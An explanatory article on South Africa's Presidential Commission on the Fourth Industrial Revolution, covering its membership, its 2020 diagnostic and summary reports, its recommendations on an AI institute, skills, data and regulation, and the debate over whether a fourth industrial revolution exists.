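# South Africa's Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution and its 2020 report

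## The Commission, its members and its diagnosis of South Africa

President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa appointed the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in April 2019 to advise on how the country should respond to artificial intelligence and other new technologies, including robotics, 3D printing, blockchain and biotechnology. The government published the Commission's findings in its official journal, the Government Gazette, on 23 October 2020.

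The Commission's report came as two documents under one notice. The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution's *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020) has about sixty pages, many of them illustrations. The Diagnostic Report, dated March 2020, is well over twice as long. The two documents give largely the same account of what is wrong with South Africa, but they make different recommendations and some of their numbers differ.

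The Commission had to align its work with the National Development Plan, the country's long-term plan to end poverty and reduce unemployment and inequality by 2030. It reduced its subject to South Africa's economic competitiveness and the wellbeing of its people, both of which were in poor shape. The Commission put the "real" unemployment rate at nearly 39%, which evidently counts people who have given up looking for work, and reported that the richest tenth of the population owned 71% of the wealth.

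### What the Commission meant by a Fourth Industrial Revolution

By the usual account, steam power started the first industrial revolution in the late eighteenth century, electricity and the assembly line brought the second about a hundred years later, and the transistor, the computer and the internet brought the third after the Second World War. The Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR) is the claim that another such era has now begun. The World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation that runs the annual Davos meeting, popularised the idea from 2015 through its founder, Klaus Schwab. According to the Forum, the new era is distinct because digital, physical and biological technologies are merging. Examples include genetic engineering, sensors that monitor a person's health, and materials modelled on living tissue.

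The Commission adopted this idea but amended it. It defined 4IR as an era in which people use "smart, connected and converged" cyber, physical and biological systems, together with "smart business models", to reshape social, economic and political life. It called this a "human-centric" approach. Its definition describes people using technologies for their own purposes, whereas the Forum's best-known description has new technologies fusing worlds and disrupting industries.

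The Commission's amended wording departs less from the Forum's than it appears to, since the Forum had also described the revolution as a chance to build a "human-centred future", in a passage that the Commission itself quoted. The amended wording depends so much on the word "smart" that it offers no way to tell whether an economy has entered the new era. Its practical use was to require any proposal to address poverty, inequality and unemployment, because the Commission wrote that technology for its own sake would be "a lost opportunity".

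The two documents differ on the related term Industry 4.0, which three Germans introduced at the Hannover trade fair in 2011. The Commission treated it as another name for 4IR in the Diagnostic Report, but in the Summary Report it called the distinction between them essential and used Industry 4.0 only for the digitisation of manufacturing. The narrower usage fits the rest of the argument better, because the argument covers clinics, schools and government services as well as factories.

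The Commission held that the economic value of the new era would come more from owning and managing data than from the machines, and it compared data to gold. It concluded that the state had to play a central role in collecting and analysing data, and that basic human rights now depended on protecting data.

### From a promise in Parliament to the Gazette

Ramaphosa first promised a "Digital Industrial Revolution Commission" in his State of the Nation Address of February 2018. Officials in his office and in the Department of Telecommunications and Postal Services, a forerunner of today's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, then changed the name. The department's *Invitation to Nominate Candidates for the Presidential Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018) did not appear in the Gazette until 4 December, with a closing date of 10 December, but it still drew about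 700 applications. According to ITWeb's *Ramaphosa's ICT commission finally takes shape* (2019), the President told Parliament in February 2019 that he had appointed the commission, but the names were not made public until 9 April.

The invitation included terms of reference. The Commission was to draw up an integrated national strategy, with detailed measures to make agriculture, finance, mining, manufacturing and information technology competitive. It was also to advise on:

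- research, and skills for the future of work
- the infrastructure for a digital economy
- the digital divide, and help for entrepreneurs and small firms
- an institution to coordinate government's 4IR programmes, and a way to measure their effect

The version printed in the Commission's report keeps nearly all of this, with one significant change. In December 2018 the Commission was to "mobilise resources" for 4IR projects, but in the later text it was only to advise on strategies for mobilising them.

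The Commission was strictly an advisory body and had no money to hand out. The Department of Telecommunications and Postal Services described it as a voluntary association of institutions and individuals. The President appointed its members and decided how long it would last. It was to meet twice a year.

Charley Lewis, an independent analyst, responded at once that two meetings a year left little room for a working body with real impact. His remarks appear in *Government pins hopes on 4IR commission*, a report by Mzekandaba (2019) for the technology news site ITWeb. Lewis also recalled that an earlier body, the National Broadband Advisory Council, had collapsed after most of its key members resigned, and that many recommendations of an earlier panel on technology policy had led to nothing.

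In practice most of the work went on between the full meetings. The members divided into eight workstreams:

- infrastructure and resources
- science, technology and innovation
- economic and social impact
- human capital and the future of work
- industrialisation and commercialisation
- policy and law
- capital markets and financing
- integration, programme management and communications

The Commission's members started work in May 2019 and presented a draft diagnosis to Ramaphosa on 7 November. The Commission then briefed a Cabinet planning meeting, which the gazetted text dates to January 2019. That must be an error for January 2020, since the Commission had no members in January 2019.

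When the draft arrived, the Presidency promised a final report by February 2020 (*President receives draft Diagnostic Report on 4IR*). The final text is dated March, but the deputy chair and the communications minister, Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, did not formally present it to the President until 6 August. In late September, Cabinet approved the report for publication (Mzekandaba, 2020, *SA's 4IR roadmap gets Cabinet nod*). It appeared in the Gazette a month later.

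The COVID-19 pandemic had begun by the time Ramaphosa received the report, and he urged the Commission to put 4IR at the centre of economic recovery, according to The Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020). The diagnosis describes the country before the pandemic, using statistics from 2019 or earlier.

### Who sat on it, and who helped to resource it

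Ramaphosa chaired the commission, though it is less clear how much of the role he performed himself. Ndabeni-Abrahams wrote in the report that he had delegated it to her office and told her to find the staff and resources. He still convened the meeting on the draft in November 2019, led the online session at which he received the final report, and signed its preface as chairperson. The minister's department ran the work day to day and supplied the secretariat. The deputy chair was Tshilidzi Marwala, vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg, whose research applies artificial intelligence to engineering, finance and medicine.

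Large telecoms and technology firms were prominent among the members. Mzekandaba picked out:

- Shameel Joosub, chief executive of the mobile operator Vodacom
- Calvo Mawela, chief executive of the pay-television group MultiChoice
- Andile Ngcaba, founder and chairman of the investment firm Convergence Partners
- Charmaine Houvet, who directed public policy in Africa for the network equipment maker Cisco
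- Leon Rolls, president of the lobby group Progressive Blacks in ICT

Rob Shuter, chief executive of Vodacom's main rival MTN, joined later.

The Commission also included Thulani Dlamini, who ran the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, the country's largest public research body, and Bernard Fanaroff, who had led South Africa's part in the Square Kilometre Array radio telescope. Rendani Mamphiswana, a doctoral student in engineering management, came from the University of Johannesburg, as did Marwala, according to the university's *UJ expertise on Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019). Xolile George headed the association of local governments. Lindiwe Matlali had founded an organisation that teaches children to code, and Aubrey Tshabalala led the Communication Workers Union.

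Official texts variously give the Commission's size as 30 or 33, and the sign-off page has 32 names. The Presidency's *President appoints Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019) lists 30 people, including Marwala but not Ramaphosa. Shuter, Tshabalala and the entrepreneur Mpho Dagada joined later, bringing the total to 33, the number that both Ramaphosa and Ndabeni-Abrahams used in the report. The sign-off page omits Marinda Kellerman. The list under Marwala's foreword also comes to 32 with him included, but it omits Busisiwe Mbuyisa instead and notes that S'onqoba Vuba had resigned. The Diagnostic Report's executive summary gives the figure as 30, and the government still used that number on the day of the handover, in The Presidency's *President Cyril Ramaphosa receives Presidential Commission Report on 4IR, 6 Aug* (2020).

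In its acknowledgements, the Commission thanked MTN Group, Vodacom South Africa, the University of Johannesburg and the University of Pretoria for helping with its "resourcing needs". Commissioners ran three of these four organisations. The Commission did not say whether the help was money, staff or research, or how much it received. It also consulted widely outside this group, and its published list of contacts includes the smaller mobile operator Cell C, Amazon Web Services, the Black Business Council, the trade union federation Cosatu and many government departments. But MTN and Vodacom had a direct commercial interest in the telecoms policy on which the Commission advised, so their support is relevant when reading its diagnosis of radio spectrum.

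### Three revolutions missed

The Commission began its case by arguing that a country must take an active part in industrial revolutions if it wants to progress, and that South Africa had not done so in any of the previous three.

The examples in the Diagnostic Report are weak evidence for this. The Commission wrote that the steam engine reached South Africa sixty years after its invention in Britain, that the first commercial flight came sixty years after the American one, and that the internet took about seven years to arrive. The flight figure cannot be right, because the first American airline service ran in 1914 and South African Airways was flying by 1934. The source cited for the steam figure is a page about the opening of a railway line in Durban, so the figure seems to refer to the locomotive rather than the steam engine. Even if the figures were sound, they would show the delay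 shrinking.

The Summary Report makes a better version of the argument. In it, the Commission acknowledged that South Africa is the most industrialised country in Africa, but said it had missed the *full benefits* of earlier revolutions because of "an interrupted history" that left most people poor and outside the economy. On this reading, South Africa industrialised but the gains went to a minority. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, supports this reading. South Africa ranked 113th of 189 countries for 2017 with a score of 0.699, which fell by a third, to 0.467, when adjusted for inequality.

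The Commission cited the kingdom of Mapungubwe to counter the idea that Africans had lacked industrial ability. The kingdom had about 5,000 people and flourished between roughly 1075 and 1220 where South Africa, Botswana and Zimbabwe now meet. Its people mined gold and traded it across the Indian Ocean. The Commission argued that industrial capability is older and more widespread than industrialisation, which is fair but gives no guidance on how to industrialise now.

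### How ready the country was

The Commission judged South Africa's readiness for 4IR to be "nascent", but the most advanced on the continent. "Nascent" is also a category in a 2018 World Economic Forum report, which the Department of Telecommunications and Postal Services had summarised when it called for Commission members. The Forum scored 100 countries on their present production base and on the drivers of future production, such as skills, innovation and trade. It called countries strong on both "leading" and those weak on both "nascent". Nine in ten of the countries assessed in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Eurasia fell into the nascent group.

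South Africa ranked first in Africa for its existing production base but second for the drivers of future production. The claim that it leads the continent is therefore not quite true of its prospects, which weakens an argument about readiness.

The Summary Report also calls the technologies themselves "nascent", but the Commission contradicted itself on this point. In one chapter it wrote that 4IR technologies had existed for some time, so the opportunity lay in commercialising them and using them to upgrade industries. In a later chapter it called most of them nascent and concluded that the task was "not necessarily to deploy them" but to take part in developing them. A government short of money would spend it quite differently depending on which view it accepted.

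The Commission relied on the Forum's Global Competitiveness Report for more detail. In 2019 South Africa rose seven places to 60th of 141 countries and ranked 46th for innovation capacity. It did best on its financial system and macroeconomic stability and worst on skills and health. The Commission called the state of the country's human capital the "biggest constraint" on its competitiveness.

The Summary Report also gives an older ranking one page earlier, placing South Africa 67th of 140 in 2018. In the Diagnostic Report, the Commission used that year's data to name health, innovation and the adoption of information technology as the country's weakest points. Health is on both lists. Innovation can hardly be both a national weakness and the "positive indication" that the Commission saw in the 46th place. The figures for internet use also differ. The Summary Report puts it at 54% of the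 population, without giving a year, while the Diagnostic Report cites a survey which found that 40% would be online in 2017. Growth in internet use may explain some of that gap.

The Commission cited more than a ranking to support its finding on skills. It reported that most existing work was domestic or unskilled, that domestic workers were the largest single group of employees, and that professionals were a small minority. Women received only 18% of the engineering doctorates awarded in 2015. Spending on research and development was 0.8% of national income in 2015/16, about half the target for 2019.

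The Commission expected 4IR to raise demand for the workers who were scarce. It quoted the Forum's estimate that 75 million jobs might be disrupted and 133 million new roles created by 2022, and concluded that the net outlook for jobs was positive after a painful transition. But those figures come from an international survey of employers and are weak evidence about South Africa, where, by the Commission's own account, many sectors were still using technology from the third industrial revolution.

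### Industrial policy, spectrum and the state's finances

If skills were the deepest problem, the Commission thought that government had made things worse by aiming its industrial policy badly. Its target was the Industrial Policy Action Plan of the Department of Trade and Industry, which backed seven traditional sectors: cars, clothing and textiles, metal fabrication, food processing, forestry, plastics and chemicals. Set against the 4IR strategies of other countries, the plan had three faults in the Commission's eyes:

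- It favoured industries that sell little to the state, so government could not use its own purchases to steer them. Britain, by contrast, was backing technology for public transport that it would itself use.
- It did not treat science and technology as concerns of industrial policy.
- It named no clear field in which South Africa meant to lead, and so spread investment over many areas with no finite list of priorities.

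The Commission weakened the first two of these charges later in the same document. Its list of the plan's main programmes included rules for buying local goods, a database of government purchases to guide the choice of products, and a group of measures on science, technology and innovation, with an innovation fund to which the Treasury had committed R1 billion. The complaint about priorities is stronger, but it also relies on a comparison with other strategies. Most of these were only two or three years old and so had few results to show, and Britain dropped its industrial strategy in 2021.

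On infrastructure, the Commission quoted a World Bank draft of June 2019 that listed delays in allocating high-demand spectrum among the main obstacles to private investment, along with uncertainty over a planned wholesale network that was to share some of it. Spectrum is the range of radio frequencies that the state licenses to mobile operators, and an operator that cannot get more of it has to put up more masts to carry the same traffic. According to the same draft, mobile broadband already reached almost everyone, but people were now divided by the price and quality of their connections. The finding on spectrum rests on the World Bank's analysis rather than that of MTN and Vodacom, which matters because both operators stood to gain from a faster release.

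The Bank criticised government for relying too much on its own resources to roll out broadband and digital services, and said some of the work had turned out inefficient, expensive or incomplete. The Commission added that state-owned companies such as Broadband Infraco and Sentech were duplicating each other's networks, and that the country was still catching up on 4G as 5G arrived. Data centres and connected factories need reliable power, and the Commission used its strongest language about water and electricity, calling their decline the "single biggest threat" to both growth and human development.

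All of this would cost money that the government did not have. The economy had grown by about 2% a year between 2010 and 2018, against the 5.4% that the National Development Plan assumed, and the Commission described the state's finances as weak. Yet macroeconomic stability appears as a national strength, probably because the Forum's indicator combines inflation with the trend in public debt, and low inflation can raise the score of a government that is running short of cash.

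The Commission concluded from the shortage that the state had little capacity to invest directly in new industries or to own them. But the state was still the largest buyer in the country. It spent most of its budget on education, health, infrastructure and policing, and it could choose to spend that money on products from firms that did not yet exist.

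## What the Commission recommended on AI, skills and data

Only one of the Summary Report's eight recommendations, the one on incentives, included the idea of using state purchases to steer new industries. The other seven dealt with skills, artificial intelligence, manufacturing, data, infrastructure, law and coordination. The Commission's Diagnostic Report contains two more lists of priorities, with eight "major" recommendations in the executive summary and seven "key" ones in the final chapter. The three lists all differ from one another. The table below compares them, using the Summary Report's headings as Mzekandaba reported them in *It's time for a revolution* (2020).

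| Summary Report | Diagnostic Report, executive summary | Diagnostic Report, final chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in human capital | Prepare the country for the future of work | Invest in human capacity |
| Set up an AI institute | Set up a National Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Set up a "creative" institute for AI, data analytics, blockchain and cybersecurity, with an African AI Forum |
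| Set up a platform for advanced manufacturing and new materials | None | None |
| Secure data and make it available for innovation | Set up a National Data Centre and a National Cybersecurity Institute; make data policy a theme of the National Research Foundation | Own the government's strategic data and secure citizens' data |
| Give incentives to future industries, platforms and uses of 4IR technologies | Give incentives for using 4IR technologies | Give incentives to future industries and uses of 4IR technologies |
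| Build 4IR infrastructure | Ensure competitive connectivity | Build infrastructure and own some of it |
| Review, amend or create policy and law | Review and update all legislation | Update regulation |
| Set up a Coordination Council | None | None |
| None | None | Create platforms for citizen participation |

Much of the variation is only in wording, but some of it would change what government did. A minister working from the Diagnostic Report's lists would not set up a Coordination Council, but would have to find money for very large data centres, fibre networks and undersea cables, which the Commission wanted the cash-strapped state to own.

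The Summary Report's list seems to be the definitive one. Marwala had explained eight recommendations one by one in a newspaper column, and the last instalment, the Mail & Guardian's *Walk the talk* (2020), has nearly the same list. However, it has an Advanced Manufacturing Institute instead of a platform, and a National Data Centre instead of a policy on securing and sharing data. In October, Ndabeni-Abrahams announced "eight key priorities" to reporters, and those described in SAnews' *4IR Commission Report Recommendations gazetted* (2020) follow the Summary Report's order.

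The Diagnostic Report ends with a further list of about seventy recommendations, which contains most of the detail. They range from free Wi-Fi hotspots in rural areas to a telecommunications satellite for all of southern Africa, and the Commission did not rank them.

### Three versions of the AI Institute

All three lists include a new institute for artificial intelligence, but the Commission never settled what kind of body it should be.

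The Summary Report appears to describe the proposed institute as a state body. The Commission called AI a "bedrock technology" and said the ability to research and apply it "must be embedded within the state". The institute would develop uses for AI in health, farming, education, energy and other sectors. It would also train people across society and make sure its work had a positive social impact. The Commission did not name a founding law, parent department or source of funding for the institute.

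It is also unclear who would control the institute. According to *Recommendations of the PC4IR Report*, an article that summarises the Commission's proposals, government was to set it up with the private sector. Companies would run pilot projects with the institute, unions would train their members in AI, and universities would help build national training.

The infrastructure chapter of the Diagnostic Report proposes a public-private partnership on AI, which South Africa would set up by law. It would build capacity in neural networks (programs that learn from examples), natural language processing (software that handles human language) and computer vision (software that interprets images). It would also deal with ethical questions, but leave basic research to the universities. The Commission wanted it to partner with TensorFlow, which is a free software library from Google, not an organisation.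 The chapter only tentatively suggests a location, "possibly situated in the Centre for Advanced Computing?"

A founding law would settle the legal form, but the Commission did not say how the state and its partners would split the costs or who would appoint the board. The ethics role makes control more important in this version, because companies that sell AI systems could end up helping to run the body that judges them.

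The final chapter describes the institute as "creative" and adds big data analytics, cybersecurity and blockchain, a shared record of transactions that no single party controls, to the fields it covers. The institute would look for African solutions in fields from engineering to the arts. The Commission's example was a continental system to pay musicians their royalties within 24 hours instead of after years. An African AI Forum would accompany the institute, but the Commission did not describe the forum's members or purpose. The Commission repeated the Summary Report's sentence about embedding research in the state, so this version of the institute also looks like a public body, again with no law or budget.

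A department could open a state institute without waiting for Parliament, but the institute would depend on that department's annual budget. A body with its own statute would take longer to create and be harder to close.

The Diagnostic Report's proposal to digitise African languages is smaller but more concrete than its proposal for an AI Institute, which had neither a starting date nor a likely funder. Language software can only work with languages that exist in digital form, and the Commission complained that a word processor underlines Xhosa words in red, as if they were mistakes. It proposed a task team to digitise the languages, with a budget and a start no later than 2021. The SETA for the arts could pay to train coders during 2020.

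### Certificates, classrooms and migrants

The Commission had named skills as the biggest constraint on competitiveness and gave them more space in its recommendations than anything else. Its central idea was to certify skills in small pieces. A worker might take a short course in data analysis, earn a certificate, go back to work and add another later. The Commission called these "stackable competencies" and wanted people to be able to leave and re-enter education throughout their lives.

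Such a system fails if new courses take years to approve, so the Commission asked for more resources for the South African Qualifications Authority to use technology to accredit courses faster. It also wanted a broader definition of the "unit standards" used in assessment, so that skills learned at work would count. It gave the whole redesign to the Human Resources Development Council, a national skills body, as a priority project for 2020.

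The Commission recommended that every school have internet access, a printer, a room for robotics and at least 25 computers, and said the Department of Basic Education would need resources to introduce a coding and robotics curriculum. If a school of 1,000 pupils used 25 computers for 25 hours a week, each pupil would get only about 37 minutes a week. In the Summary Report, the Commission was less enthusiastic about equipment and saw "greater potential" in teaching computational thinking, which means breaking a problem into steps that a computer could follow.

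The Commission proposed a national project to train teachers in digital literacy, critical thinking and creativity. Teachers would also get continuous training in their subjects, in addition to the usual five- or ten-day workshops. The Commission wanted young children to study music and art, and every student in a technical or scientific field to take a social science module, because it expected the jobs left after automation to demand more social skill.

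All of this would take years, and the Commission also wanted to attract people who already had the skills. It proposed amending section 19(4) of the Immigration Act to mention 4IR skills, and welcoming entrepreneurs as well as academics. In an earlier chapter it set the condition that South Africans should learn the same skills so that they could take over. It also hoped that young people would make South Africa a net exporter of skills by working online for clients abroad. The country could do both by importing a few specialists and selling the work of many others, but the Commission gave no numbers for either.

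### What the SETA proposal would mean for R1 billion

The Commission wanted to redirect money the SETAs already had for training. It proposed that Parliament amend the Skills Development Act so that each SETA spent 20% of its annual budget on 4IR initiatives in the first two years and 50% in years three to five. By 2028 the whole budget would have to align with 4IR. A new "super-SETA" would oversee the spending through agreements with the existing SETAs.

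A hypothetical SETA with a steady budget of R1 billion a year would spend R200 million on 4IR training in each of the first two years and R500 million in each of the next three. That comes to R1.9 billion, or 38% of its five-year budget. The money left for everything else would fall from R800 million a year to R500 million, and then to nothing by 2028.

The Commission gave no starting year for the timetable, and several of the likely ones cause problems. If it started in 2021, the fifth year would be 2025, and there would be no percentage for 2026 or 2027. If it started in 2023, 4IR spending would have to double between 2027 and 2028. If it started in 2024, the fifth year would be 2028, so the SETA would have to meet both the 50% and 100% targets that year.

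How much other training would lose depends on what counts as 4IR, which the Commission left to a later framework to define. Under a loose definition, a SETA could add a computer module to its existing courses. A strict definition would force it to stop training welders who do not use the new technologies, even though the Commission also wanted to strengthen existing sectors and save as many jobs as possible. The Commission justified the final target by saying that 4IR "would be mainstream by then". If that proved true, the target would change little, but otherwise it would take money from training that people still needed.

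The Commission also wanted SETAs to fund a manufacturing skills programme and creative industry hubs in townships. Those projects might help fill the quota, but they would draw on the same money as the short courses.

### Owning data and opening it up

The Commission wanted the state to own its data and earn money from it. It cited NaTIS, the national traffic information system, as a case where private ownership of state data had let a firm "hold the State to ransom". It argued that state ownership would save the government money and create new income when the state analysed the data.

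The wider aim was data sovereignty, under which the state owns its strategic data and South Africa keeps the economic benefit of data produced there. The Commission called this "beneficiation", a mining term for processing raw materials at home instead of exporting them. It did not say which data were strategic. It also hoped other countries would send their data to South Africa for analysis, which they could not do if they adopted the same policy.

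The Commission wanted the state to share its data as well as own it. The Summary Report proposed that government put its records into standard formats and release anonymised datasets so that outsiders could help improve public services. It also proposed strengthening Comsec, the state's cybersecurity company, and exploring the appointment of a Chief Data Officer.

The Diagnostic Report's plan is more commercial. Software developers would get access to state data on driving licences, property, court cases, births, deaths, social grants and municipal bills. Companies might pay a commercial price, while researchers would pay less or nothing. A new profession of "open big data brokers" would take data from several departments and turn it into products.

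The Commission acknowledged a tension between open data and privacy and called for a balance, but did not say where it lay. Its own examples show the difficulty. A file on social grants is most useful to a researcher if it includes each person's age, suburb and payment dates, but those details may identify someone even after an official deletes the name. Deleting more details protects people better but makes the file less useful. People become even easier to identify when brokers combine several files.

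The Commission's model for data sharing was an arrangement that let banks verify identity against the Department of Home Affairs' fingerprint data. Such checks cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to establish who somebody is, so privacy depends on rules about who may run them and what they may keep.

The Commission gave conflicting advice on enforcing such rules. In its recommendations, it wrote that the Information Regulator, which protects personal data, might need more funding and a greater role. But in the infrastructure chapter, it proposed merging that regulator with the communications regulator and the Film and Publications Board. The merged body would also handle cybersecurity, and would be independent but funded through the Department. In the same chapter, the Commission relied on "clear rules of self-regulation" to protect privacy in the new data market.

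In South Africa, "data" also means the mobile internet access people buy for their phones. The Commission wrote that the cost of this data to poor people "might be the most critical issue" in the country's response to 4IR. Yet none of the three priority lists mentions the price, though "competitive connectivity" may have been meant to cover it. The Commission called for "clear measures" to reduce the cost but set no target price or deadline. Its most relevant practical ideas were the rural Wi-Fi hotspots, free satellite access for marginalised communities, and talks with neighbouring countries to let people use their data across the region.

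### Light rules for AI

The Commission worried mainly that regulation would be too slow. It wanted experts and others to draw up ethical principles, partly so that laws would "not slow down the uptake of 4IR". Its recommendations include no general AI law, no list of forbidden uses and no rule on who pays when an AI system causes harm.

The skills chapter of the Diagnostic Report has firmer ideas, which the Commission adapted from an international commission on the future of work. It calls for people, not software, to take the final decisions that affect workers. It also calls for rules on the use of data and on accountability for algorithms at work, and for online platforms to respect minimum rights. The Commission left the rule about final decisions out of its last chapter.

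The Commission recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries a new product under controlled conditions while government watches. Both can then see how the product affects consumers, businesses and the economy before the company goes through the full regulatory process. The Commission also proposed policy labs, in which officials would work with citizens, academics and businesses to test the effects of a policy before adopting it. It cited Rwanda as an example of such collaboration, which worked with the World Economic Forum on drone rules based on a drone's mission as well as its physical specifications.

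The Commission was more tentative about industry self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own standards, and wrote that South Africa "may explore" it. It quoted the Forum's view that self-regulation is an important tool in healthcare, mining and professional sport. Healthcare and mining are weak precedents, because both also have public regulators with legal powers.

The Commission proposed an institute to train legislators to be "science literate", so that they would understand the technologies well enough to write good law. In the Summary Report, it extended the training to state executives and picked out for review the laws on space, disaster management, the weather service and the state-owned signal distributor Sentech. It wanted the review to consider "co-ownership of closed data", which is hard to reconcile with its demand elsewhere that the state keep ownership of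 all its data.

### The Coordination Council and the first twelve months

The Commission wanted the Coordination Council to be in the Presidency, Mzekandaba reported. Business organisations, unions, universities and colleges would have seats on it, and every government department would need someone responsible for 4IR, according to *Recommendations of the PC4IR Report*. The Council was to prevent duplication between programmes, and government might merge some teams and budgets. Marwala wrote in the Mail & Guardian that none of the recommendations could go ahead without the Council.

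The Council's authority is unclear, because the Gazette would give it much less power than *Recommendations of the PC4IR Report* would. In the Gazette, the Council would "interface" with departments, which would be responsible for coordinating implementation, finding resources and accounting for results. In *Recommendations*, the Council would have those responsibilities and deal with other departments through the communications department.

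Marwala wanted the Council to have its own budget, but in the same column he cited a Reserve Bank forecast that the economy could shrink by 6.1% in 2020. He thought collaboration with the private sector might solve the funding problem.

The Summary Report ends with a twelve-month roadmap that consists mostly of further planning. Government was to review and adopt the recommendations, set up the Council, and develop detailed implementation strategies for skills, citizens' data, future industries, infrastructure and regulation.

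The Commission did not give a cost in rand for any of its recommendations. At most, it proposed shares of existing money, such as the SETA percentages and about a fifth of radio spectrum fees to fund a research body on spectrum and software.

The report named the bodies responsible for some of its proposals, but not for the most important ones. It suggested that the Technology Innovation Agency and the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research could give start-ups free access to laboratories. The trade and science departments were to audit industries at risk of disruption. But the report assigned no department to set up the AI Institute, appoint a Chief Data Officer or make mobile data cheaper.

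Ziyanda Ngcobo, a lawyer at the firm Webber Wentzel, likewise found too little detail on who would deliver the proposals, what they would cost and how anyone would measure success. The terms of reference in the Government Gazette (2018) had called for ways to measure the effect of 4IR programmes. The Commission planned to check its preferred scenario against the World Economic Forum's competitiveness criteria and the United Nations' Human Development Index. Those measures change for many reasons, so they could not show whether a programme had worked.

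Some of these gaps exist because the Commission had not finished its work. In the gazetted text, it still called the Diagnostic Report a "first draft" and planned more consultations before settling on a strategy. The text also includes a 30 November deadline for public feedback, apparently left over from 2019.

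## Objections to the report and the answers to them

Much of the criticism relevant to the Commission's report is about 4IR policy in general, and some of it appeared in 2019, before the report existed. The complaints about legal change, missing detail and poor drafting are about the report itself.

### Whether there is a fourth revolution

Ian Moll, an education researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, argued in *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’* (2023) that no fourth industrial revolution is under way. He was criticising the general idea rather than the Commission's report, but if he is right, the Commission built a national strategy on a slogan. He defined an industrial revolution as a transformation of every part of industrial society, including its economy, culture and politics. That requires more than a revolution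 in technology, and he argued that there isn't even a technological revolution.

Moll searched more than 320 websites and about 150 journal articles for the technologies that people associate with 4IR, and then traced the most common ones to their origins:

- Artificial intelligence began as a research field in the 1950s, and the first artificial neural network that could learn patterns dates from 1957.
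- The first digitally programmed industrial robot started work in 1961.
- Staff at Carnegie Mellon University wired up a vending machine in the early 1980s so that they could check from their desks whether the drinks were cold. It was reputedly the first "Internet of Things".
- Two cryptographers described a secure chain of blocks in 1991, long before Bitcoin.

He concluded that all of these are gradual developments of the third revolution, the one that brought computers and the internet.

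Marwala, the Commission's deputy chair, replied in the same journal with *The Fourth Industrial Revolution has arrived* (2023). He accepted that 4IR grew out of earlier digital technology but held that its scale, scope and complexity make it a separate revolution. He wrote that the third revolution digitised infrastructure while the fourth is making it intelligent, and that machines will eventually exceed human intelligence. He also saw the COVID-19 pandemic as proof, because people used AI to predict outbreaks and sift data on possible vaccine side effects.

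A second reply came from the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution South Africa. In *Defining the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Ntlatlapa (2023) pointed out that Schwab had defined 4IR by the fusion of digital, physical and biological technologies, and argued that a history of each technology on its own therefore does not address Schwab's claim. His examples of this fusion were artificial organs and devices that influence brain activity. But he conceded that Moll was right about the individual technologies.

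In *Scientific revolution, industrial revolution, technological revolution or revolutionary technology?*, Moll (2023) answered that robotics and the Internet of Things are already fusions, and that the examples offered as revolutionary are often mundane. Those in Marwala's book on 4IR include a car app that warns tired drivers and the tap-and-go payment system on the Gautrain, the fast railway between Johannesburg and Pretoria. The pandemic increased the use of digital technology, but this does not show that a new era has begun.

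Moll is more convincing than Marwala about history. Marwala even counted the popularity of the 4IR idea among governments and academics as evidence for the revolution, but an idea can be popular and wrong. Moll was much less convincing about AI. He wrote that even sophisticated computers seem incapable of common sense, and supported this with a quotation from a 1986 book. That claim is less plausible now, and Marwala's argument from machine intelligence is stronger than when he made it. They would probably still disagree, because Marwala judges a revolution by the impact of its technology, while Moll looks for a break with the previous era across the whole of society.

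Chris Callaghan's *Revisiting how scientific research drives technological change: The Fifth Industrial Revolution* (2023) took up the same dispute and called for a better theory of technological change.

*Debunking the Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Moll, 2022) rejects the view that the dispute over the label is only semantic, arguing that the label hides the deepening exploitation of poorer countries and people. Much of the Commission's report, though, would still apply under another name. Cheaper data and better-trained teachers would help in any era, and the Commission itself wrote that 4IR "builds on the ongoing digital revolution". The label matters most where it determines who gets money. Under the proposal for SETAs to devote a rising share of their budgets to 4IR, officials would have to decide which training courses count as 4IR, an era that even its defenders define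 loosely.

### Whether access should come first

Alison Gillwald, who headed the think tank Research ICT Africa, argued in *Fourth Industrial Revolution no quick fix* (2019) that hype about 4IR was distracting South Africa from reducing inequality and from creating the conditions for a digital economy that includes everyone. She warned that new technology does not automatically raise wages or productivity, citing the previous revolution as evidence. A few weeks later, in *SA must be wary of big promises made about 4IR* (2019), she added that government had already moved attention and resources to 4IR, ahead of "more mundane, but essential" policies on inclusion.

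She was writing a year before the Gazette published the report, and the Commission agreed with much of what she said. It warned that accelerating without fully considering inequality could widen the gap. It wanted government to speed up its spectrum policy as a step towards universal internet access, particularly for poor and isolated people. Its infrastructure recommendation also covered energy, water, health and education, which it called fundamental to both wellbeing and 4IR.

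The Commission preferred teaching computational thinking in schools to deploying "a suite of technological artefacts", which is a fair answer to the suspicion that it wanted technology for its own sake. But it also asked for at least 25 computers in every school. Children who read badly will struggle with coding lessons too, and the Commission knew about this problem, since its references include an article on South Africa's "reading crisis". It recommended literacy and numeracy for young children in the same line as digital literacy, but didn't say which should be funded first.

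The two sides differ mainly on that question of order. Gillwald thought the basics were losing out to 4IR. The Commission wanted to do both at once because it feared that late starters would fall further and further behind. It cited the "Matthew effect", the sociologist Robert Merton's 1968 term for an early advantage that grows over time, and applied it to the gap between early adopters of technology and everyone else. But the same effect works within a country. If the state pays for advanced factories and supercomputers before poor households can afford to go online, the people who already have skills and connections will gain the most.

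Gillwald's objection holds up well on data prices, which are its clearest test. The Commission thought the cost of data for poor people might be the most critical issue, yet left it off its priority lists. Several years later, Chiwewe and Marivate's mostly favourable account of South African AI policy, *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens*, still counted high data costs and the digital divide among the main obstacles.

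### Whether business had too much influence

The heads of Vodacom, MTN and MultiChoice all sat on the Commission, and two of those companies contributed resources to it. The leader of the Communication Workers Union joined only after the first thirty appointments. Readers could easily suspect the report of favouring business.

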